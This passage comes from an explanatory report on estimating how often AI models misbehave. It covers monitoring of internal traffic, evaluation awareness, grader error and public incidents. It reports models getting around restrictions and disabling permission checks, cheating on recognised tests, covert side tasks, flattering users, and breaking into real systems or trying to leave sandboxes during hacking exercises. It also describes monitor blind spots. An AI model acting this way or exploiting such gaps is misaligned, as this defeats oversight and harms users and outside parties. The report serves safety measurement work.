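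Reports from staff and partners have no denominator, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing odd happened. Automated monitoring can supply one. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ran a monitor over records of internal traffic. It detected the model getting around a restriction to achieve some version of a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single task.

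Two kinds of behaviour were rarer still, each occurring in fewer than 0.001% of completions. The model planned to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, or it took erratic but fairly harmless actions. The monitor found no overt malice, long-running deception or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

Monitoring can detect much rarer behaviour than tests can, because staff traffic is much more plentiful and staff generate it anyway. Anthropic's automated audit had about 4,100 sessions. By the rule of three, even if none had shown a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one session in 1,400. Anthropic says that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of audit sessions to characterise, and it regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

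The denominator is hard to interpret because Anthropic's internal traffic includes both "organic" work, meaning tasks that employees wanted done, and transcripts of evaluations. Let *e* be the share of monitored completions that come from evaluations and *r* the pooled failure rate. If every failure happened in organic work, the organic rate would be *r*/(1 − *e*). The table applies this formula to a pooled rate of 0.01%, with invented values for *e*. The last column assumes that failures are independent.

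| Evaluations' share of completions | Highest possible rate in organic work | Chance of at least one failure in a 200-completion task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18% |

Pooling organic work with evaluations can also make the figure higher than the organic rate. Many evaluations tempt a model to misbehave, so they could account for most of the failures, and the organic rate could then be well below 0.01%. It is probably not zero, since some of the card's examples look like ordinary work, such as reviewing code. Publishing separate rates for the two would settle the question.

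The numerator includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. In several of the card's examples, another safeguard blocked the model's command. The rate of actual harm to Anthropic's systems should therefore be lower than the rate of attempts, but a customer without such a safeguard would be more exposed.

Anthropic thinks that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Claude Mythos 5 did. Fable 5.1 may be slightly more inclined to distort a user's wishes when it instructs other agents, but Anthropic had changed its safeguards and its instructions for those agents in the meantime. Either change could have affected the rate of distortion on its own.

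### What a monitor can miss

A monitor fails to report misconduct if it never receives the record or if it misreads it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose testing separately whether monitors cover every setting in which a lab uses its models internally and whether they would detect a rogue agent. The first test concerns the sampling frame, and the second concerns measurement error.

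Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company expanded its offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". Some uses were therefore outside the frame before, and a few may still be. If the newly covered work is riskier, the measured rate could rise even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of OpenAI's monitor by two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. They had access to internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they estimated that the monitor was intended to cover between 75 and 94% of the work that agents did using OpenAI's strongest models, and 99.2%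 of employees' use of Codex.

If a share *m* of traffic goes unmonitored and fails *k* times as often as the rest, the true failure rate is the measured rate times 1 − *m* + *mk*. If *k* is 10, the true rate is 3.25 times the measured rate at 75% coverage, 1.54 times at 94% and 1.07 times at 99.2%. Coverage for Codex therefore looked high enough that even a large difference in behaviour between monitored and unmonitored traffic would hardly affect the estimate.

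In practice, however, the monitor did not check the steps in which agents summarize their earlier work, which they do when they run out of room in their context window. Constantin gives METR's estimate that the monitor therefore missed roughly a tenth of the Codex traffic it should have checked between May and July. With *k* still at 10, this gap would raise the multiplier for Codex from 1.07 to almost 2. The missed traffic also came mainly from long tasks, because those are where agents usually need to summarize. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the review and fixed it while the review was under way.

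When the review began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The earlier gap does not affect a published rate for employees' coding tasks, but it does affect a claim that no model has attacked the lab's systems, because that claim also covers training runs.

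Even a deliberate search for incidents can leave out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to outside systems but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with a first automated stage passing 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident, because its transcript was not among them.

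Monitors also miss cases, especially when they work in stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated filter catches 80% of real cases, a second model passes on 80% of those, and a human reviewer recognises 80% of the remainder. Only 51% would be counted, so the true rate would be about twice the published one. A model that tries to hide what it is doing would lower the detection rate at these stages.

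In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than all the other models at completing covert side tasks without being detected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean monitoring record is therefore better evidence that the model isn't taking clumsy shortcuts, which it makes little effort to hide, than that it isn't carrying out long-running deception.

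OpenAI's monitoring figures show a different counting problem, because they combine ordinary work with red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model by staff). SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (complete records of an agent's work) over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, but many of those came from red-teaming. If the total were 20 million, 1,000 alerts would be 5 per 100,000. If 800 of them came from red-teaming, the rate for ordinary work would be about 1 per 100,000.

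### OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks

Monitoring measures failures only after staff start using a model. To estimate them in advance, Williams and colleagues replayed employees' earlier Codex sessions in a simulated environment. They used roughly 120,000 trajectories, sampled uniformly from the internal traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

The sample therefore represents only the sessions that OpenAI could reconstruct, which may differ from the rest. Work on live services is probably harder to reconstruct than work on a self-contained program, and an agent can do more damage on a live service. A lab could check for a difference by comparing the monitor's alert rates for the included and excluded sessions, since the monitor can run on the record of a session without a working copy of the code.

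The researchers could not run an unreleased model on real systems because it might cause the harms they wanted to predict, so they had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. To keep these realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

They then showed another GPT-5.4-based model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. The test was demanding because the researchers had also repeatedly improved the judge's instructions. However, other models might still be able to tell the sessions apart, including the one whose behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

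When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real internal use. Mismatches between the simulated and real environments had caused the largest errors in the ChatGPT study, so this result is encouraging for the hardest part of the method. But using the same model doesn't test the other source of error, that employees may bring different work to a new model. The researchers also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, and comparing those with its measured rates would test both sources together.

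Even in a sample of 120,000 trajectories, a behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 would have about a 30% chance of not appearing.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It raised the rating from very low after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case for the low rating.

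Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. If a model is safe because of what it can't do, a low failure rate in this year's staff traffic gives little assurance about a more capable successor.

METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would give a reassuring result for 99% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.8, so a reassuring result would lower the odds that a model is dangerous by only about a fifth. Someone could still accept Anthropic's conclusion for other reasons, but the monitoring would add very little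 support for it.

Anthropic's internal version of the report includes examples that the public version leaves out, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader who relied on the published figures would therefore probably trust the monitor too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they did not inspect the monitor, whereas METR and Redwood had inspected OpenAI's. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter its conclusions.

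Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public measurements of how well the company oversees its agents. Future reviewers may also see more, because the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, an evaluator could separate real work from evaluations, estimate how much traffic escapes the monitor, and plant known failures to see how many reach a human.

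### When a rate carries over to customers' agents

Some conclusions from staff use apply to customers more readily than others. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model across its uses, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. Pervasive misalignment should show up in staff coding sessions as well as in a customer's accounts department, so finding no sign of it among staff is evidence against it in both places. But a fault that appears only when an agent handles medical records could be common in hospitals and absent from the lab.

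To carry over an actual rate, it helps to split it into two parts. For getting around restrictions,

failure rate = share of actions that meet a restriction × share of those restrictions the model tries to get around

Suppose a lab's agents meet a restriction once every 1,000 actions and try to get around 5% of them, which gives 5 attempts per 100,000 actions. A customer whose permissions are badly set up might meet one every 50 actions. If the model reacted in the same way, there would be 100 attempts per 100,000 actions, or 20 times the lab's rate. How often restrictions get in the way depends on the workplace, but the reaction to them is at least partly a property of the model. The 5% is therefore more likely to carry over to the customer than the overall rate of attempts, provided that the restrictions and the pressure to finish the task are similar.

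The customer's agent also has to be the same system as the one staff used. Some requests to Fable 5.1 trigger a safety classifier that hands them to an older model. In one set of Gray Swan's attacks on coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the Fable 5.1 requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Ordinary work should trigger far fewer handovers, but a rate measured on Fable 5.1 alone would still not apply to the requests that an older model answers.

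Staff may also have weaker protections than customers. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. If some of the monitored sessions lacked safeguards that customers always have, the staff rate could overstate the customers' risk. But it could understate the harm to customers who give an agent broad permissions and rarely check its work, even if the model misbehaves equally often for them.

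The staff rate is a reasonable first estimate for a software company that uses the same agent, safeguards and permissions for similar coding work. To estimate the rate for a bank or a hospital, the lab would need a sample of that customer's sessions, or at least a count of how often its agents run into restrictions. Many organisations could supply that count from their permission logs without letting the lab read the work.

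## Models that recognise tests and graders that misjudge

Even with the right mix of prompts, the measured failure rate can be wrong if the model recognises the test or the grader misjudges responses. The lab can mistake either problem for coverage error because it sees only a gap between the failure rate in testing and the rate in deployed traffic.

### Mode effects

People's answers to a survey depend partly on how the researchers ask. Someone who reports heavy drinking on a private web form may report less to a telephone interviewer. Survey researchers call this a mode effect. To measure it, they can randomly assign people to the web form or the telephone and compare the answers.

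Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can bias a safety test in a similar way. Suppose a model fails at a rate *R* when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate *N* when it doesn't. If the share of runs it takes for tests is higher by *w* in the evaluation than in otherwise identical real use, the evaluation is off by

*w*(*R* − *N*)

If a model recognises 95% of tests, and fails 1% of the tests it recognises and 2% of those it doesn't, the measured failure rate is too low by 0.95 percentage points. If the two failure rates are equal, the error is zero however often the model recognises a test. A lab therefore has to measure both how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

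### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

In their study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.2 recognises tests. The model replied in real ChatGPT conversations, replays of them, and traditional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each complete record and classified it as ordinary use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the task's grading or oversight.

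| Source | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question test) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

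The detector relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Replayed conversations were thus about as hard to tell from ordinary use as real ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment, so it had written the earlier replies itself. In a forecast before release, an older model would have written those replies, and the new model might detect this.

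The detector's scores also overstate what the model noticed while it worked, because the detector read the whole record afterwards and answered a direct question. It labelled almost every run of the 15 scheming tests as a test, but in eight of those tests GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. Across all runs, the reasoning mentioned one 26.80% of the time, mostly because of a single test on sabotage of safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.68%. The average rate is about 4.5% when the 15 tests are weighted equally.

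### Why recognition does not prove changed behaviour

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, but in many of the scenarios misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it must follow every instruction, including dangerous ones, to pass.

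When a model talks less about tests, the change is just as hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of this training stage to 2.7% at release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders.

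In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure both whether the model recognised tests and whether this influenced its behaviour. An investigator model with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the investigator found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Nobody can adjust the failure rate without that information, because the affected choices could have been better or worse than the model's usual ones.

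A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

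### Experiments that change what the model believes

The most direct way to estimate *R* − *N* is to change the model's belief about the test while keeping the task the same. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in production.

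Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A correct description and an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was also largest for the models that most often misidentified the objective. This suggests that some models fail because they mistake the evaluation for a different kind of test, such as one that rewards finishing the task whatever the consequences.

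*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern. In runs where the model recognised a test, it complied with the request 32.1 percentage points more often when it took the test to be about capabilities rather than safety. When the researchers inserted one belief or the other into the model's reasoning, compliance differed by 21.9 points between two of the inserted phrases, although the effect varied a lot with the wording.

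Other experiments found that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with its good behaviour depending partly on recognising tests, but the same patterns may also help a model spot requests that really are suspicious.

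peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut. The line told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one line and one environment. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare announcement did not. If the result holds up, it is bad news for comparisons between successive models. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it, so a test that both models recognised would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

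A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias a result in either direction, so a lab has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test rather than just add a safety margin to every failure rate.

### Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use

Researchers can also try to remove the signs of a test from the prompt. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) started with 371 role-play prompts that were not written to be realistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each, and a detector based on a Llama model's internal activity selected the most realistic one. Six models then answered both the original and the rewritten prompts, and grader models labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

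On average, rewriting reduced deceptive answers by about 25 percentage points, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The drop in deception ranged from 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B to a statistically insignificant 3 points for the smallest model, GPT OSS 20B. The test versions of these prompts therefore made models look less trustworthy, although Xiong and colleagues begin by worrying that benchmarks make models look too trustworthy.

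It is doubtful how much of the change came from evaluation awareness. Only 26.4% of the rewritten prompts passed the detector's threshold for realistic use, up from 14.8%, so most still looked like tests. In the example Xiong and colleagues print, the rewrite also changes the task. In the original, the model plays an employee who spreads false rumours about a colleague, and it has to write the employee's next line. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on turning people against that colleague. A model could reasonably play the part but refuse to give the advice, even if it did not suspect a test. Similarly, if a survey changed its questions when it moved from telephone to web, researchers could not attribute the difference in answers to the mode.

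*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends pairing test-like prompts with realistic ones, checking that both versions mean the same thing, and controlling for format, such as multiple-choice layout. In its experiments on open models, the effect on safety depended on which kind of cue the researchers changed and which grader scored the answers. One set of rewritten prompts scored by one grader is therefore weak evidence about evaluation awareness in general.

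### False alarms when failures are rare

False alarms can inflate the measured failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses. It will flag 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 99,990 harmless responses. The measured rate is about 109 per 100,000, nearly 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false alarms.

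In general, if *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the grader catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of responses it flags is

*a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Missed failures affect the observed rate much less than false alarms do when *p* is small. A grader that caught half of the failures would flag 105 responses per 100,000 instead of 109. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false alarms enter the relative error as *f*/*p*, which grows without limit as failures become rarer. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of about 1% for the grader in the example. Above that, the observed rate is too low.

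Some graders raise far fewer false alarms than this one. In OpenAI's study, the grader for extremism flagged 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies in deployed traffic, so its false-alarm rate there can hardly have been higher than 0.0008%. But false alarms could account for all of those flags. Comparing the forecasts with deployed traffic would not reveal this, because the same grader produced both rates.

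### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives the correct 10 per 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for graders that are language models. The formula requires *s* and *f* to differ, since otherwise the denominator is zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* assumes *s* is larger than *f*, meaning the grader does better than chance. If *s* is only slightly larger, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

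The flagged share must also be at least as large as the false-alarm rate, or the corrected share is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 94 pairs that people had labelled as different, it wrongly called three similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study therefore sets the corrected share to zero whenever GPT-5.4 flags less than 3.2% of pairs. A grader with that false-alarm rate would be useless for measuring a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000.

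If the grader flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for agents that handle customer transactions. The grader found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. When a grader misses most failures, a flagged share near zero is very weak evidence about the true failure rate.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing the false-alarm rate, *f*, accurately. In the example with 109 flags per 100,000, estimating *f* at 0.09% instead of 0.1% would give a corrected failure rate of 21 per 100,000, and estimating it at 0.11% would give a negative rate. To know *f* within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, the lab would need human labels for about 380,000 harmless responses. With only 1,000, it would have a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms. If it saw none, it would take *f* to be zero, and the correction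 would raise the rate from 109 to 121 per 100,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing the confidence interval by choosing how to divide the human labels between failures and harmless responses. When failures are this rare, nearly all the labels should go to harmless responses, because most of the uncertainty comes from *f*.

Having people check every flag is usually less work. In the example, they would read 109 responses and find nine real failures. They would still miss the one the grader did not flag, because searching the other 99,891 responses for it would be impractical. The confirmed count therefore tends to be too low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used this approach for metagaming in ChatGPT traffic and confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies. AISI similarly treats the cheating rates from one of its monitors as lower bounds, after checking the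 monitor against examples that staff had identified by hand. Those examples may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody found, so the monitor may miss more than the check suggests.

### Graders validated on staff prompts

The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the responses it scores as on the responses used to validate it. Staff prompts tend to be easier to grade, because a blunt request leaves little doubt about whether the answer is harmful. In long public conversations, the grader can miss the context, and it may mistake harmless slang, jokes or fiction for harm.

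Suppose a grader catches 95% of failures on staff prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but catches only 60% on public conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If the true public failure rate is 10 per 100,000, the grader will flag about 56 per 100,000. Correcting that figure with the staff error rates gives an estimate of about 48, nearly five times the true rate. A lab that saw few failures on its staff prompts might well conclude that public users make much riskier requests.

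The error can also hide real failures. If the validation set consists of borderline cases, the grader might have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% there but only 0.005% on public traffic, where most requests are plainly harmless. If the true failure rate on public traffic were 10 per 100,000 and the grader caught 90% of failures, it would flag 14 per 100,000. The correction would assume 100 of every 100,000 were false alarms and reduce the estimate to zero.

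*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* makes the same point about online platforms, where widely seen or risky posts may be harder to judge than those in a convenient validation set. Similarly, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the grader judges all of them equally well. That assumption could fail for a new model that writes more persuasive excuses.

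### How to tell these errors from coverage error

A lab can separate the causes by running prompts from two sources in two settings. In this invented example, it runs 10,000 prompts from staff and 10,000 from the public, first in its usual test environment and then with the real product's system prompt, tools and software. The table shows failures per 1,000 runs.

| Source of prompts | Test environment | Product environment |
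|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5 | 10 |
| Public | 20 | 40 |

A lab that compared only staff prompts in the test environment with public prompts in the product would see an eightfold gap and might attribute all of it to coverage. The full table shows that the prompts account for a factor of four and the setting for a factor of two. The two factors will not always multiply like this. If the model recognised tests only when the prompt came from staff, changing the environment would change the top row but not the bottom row.

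OpenAI used the same logic to separate environment error from changes in users' conversations and to compare WildChat with recent ChatGPT traffic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) applies it to test recognition. AISI collected records of its own staff's work with Claude Code so that it could examine whether a model recognises a test because of the task or because of the environment.

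A difference between environments could come from the model's awareness of the test, or from a broken tool or a missing safeguard. To check, the lab can keep the environment fixed and change only what it tells the model about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the failure rate barely changes, a technical mismatch is the more likely cause.

The lab also needs to check the grader separately for each of the four combinations, because a grader that raises more false alarms on public prompts would make the bottom row look worse even if the model behaved the same. People should label a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses from each combination without knowing their source. This works at the rates in the table, where even the smallest cell has about 50 failures. At a rate of 10 failures per 100,000, that cell would contain about one, and the lab would have to study a more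 common failure or sample risky prompts with known probabilities and weight the results.

Finally, a model can recognise a test from the prompt itself, which may explain part of the fourfold difference between staff and public prompts. The lab can have someone rewrite a sample of staff prompts in the style of public ones, and ask other people to confirm that each rewrite makes the same request as its original. If the model fails on the rewritten prompts about as often as on the public ones, the staff had covered the right subjects and only the style was wrong. If it still fails as rarely as it did on the originals, the staff prompts are probably missing some of what the public asks for.

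## Failures that internal testing missed

A lab can run planned experiments to separate coverage error from measurement error. When a failure reaches the public, outsiders usually have only the lab's own account of what it tested and how the problem got through. In some of these accounts, the lab's decision to release the model despite a warning was also a cause.

### Bing Chat and AI Overviews

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model, in February 2023. In blog posts that month, it said that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to replies that were unhelpful or didn't match the intended tone, and that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about ten. Microsoft first responded by limiting sessions to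 five turns, which restricted the product to the kind of use it had tested.

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, for users in the United States. One summary recommended eating a small rock every day. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that the company had prepared with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on part of its live traffic. But practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, and other people seemed to be typing nonsense to produce errors. The launch had therefore changed what people searched for. Gaps in coverage do not explain every error, though. Another summary answered an ordinary cooking question with advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue, which came from a forum joke.

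### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers on its staff also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users who still have the old one.

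OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

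The offline tests did not cover sycophancy, a gap that would have been easy to fill. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. A policy expert could have quickly written such a prompt for the tests.

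The A/B test had much better coverage, because the participants were real users with their own questions, but its measurement was weak. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes how sycophantic models can exploit quirks in their human raters, so that answers look better without being better. In an invented example, 98% of users have ordinary conversations, and their approval rises from 80% to 82% with the new model. The other 2% want support for a harmful belief, and their approval rises from 60% to 90%. Overall approval rises from 79.6% to 82.2%. Weighting can't correct this, because approval rises in both groups, and most where the model does the most harm.

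The trial was also not independent of the training. One change in the update rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users, and those ratings were among the trial's measures, so a higher approval rate was partly a sign that the training had worked. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial would tend to have the same weakness.

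OpenAI then had to choose between good scores and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from trial users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers were right, but it is hard to say how much evidence their doubts provided. If testers voice doubts about 80% of bad updates and 40% of harmless ones, their doubts only double the odds that an update is bad. A lab could estimate these rates by recording testers' impressions of every update and comparing them with what happened after release.

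The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking launches over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the A/B results look good. For some releases, it planned an extra "alpha" phase in which volunteers could give feedback. These volunteers may notice flattery sooner than most people, but probably few of them are in a crisis.

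OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's most serious published cases came from tests of its models' hacking ability. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three.

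All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Claude's task in each exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned a fictional target that shared a real company's name. In four runs it attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it identified the system as real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but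 stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

These exercises measured whether a model could break into a system. Anthropic used separate alignment tests to check whether a model would respect a boundary, but it acknowledges that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. In June, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour in pre-release tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it built simulated scenarios that resembled them, and the two models behaved differently.

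| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

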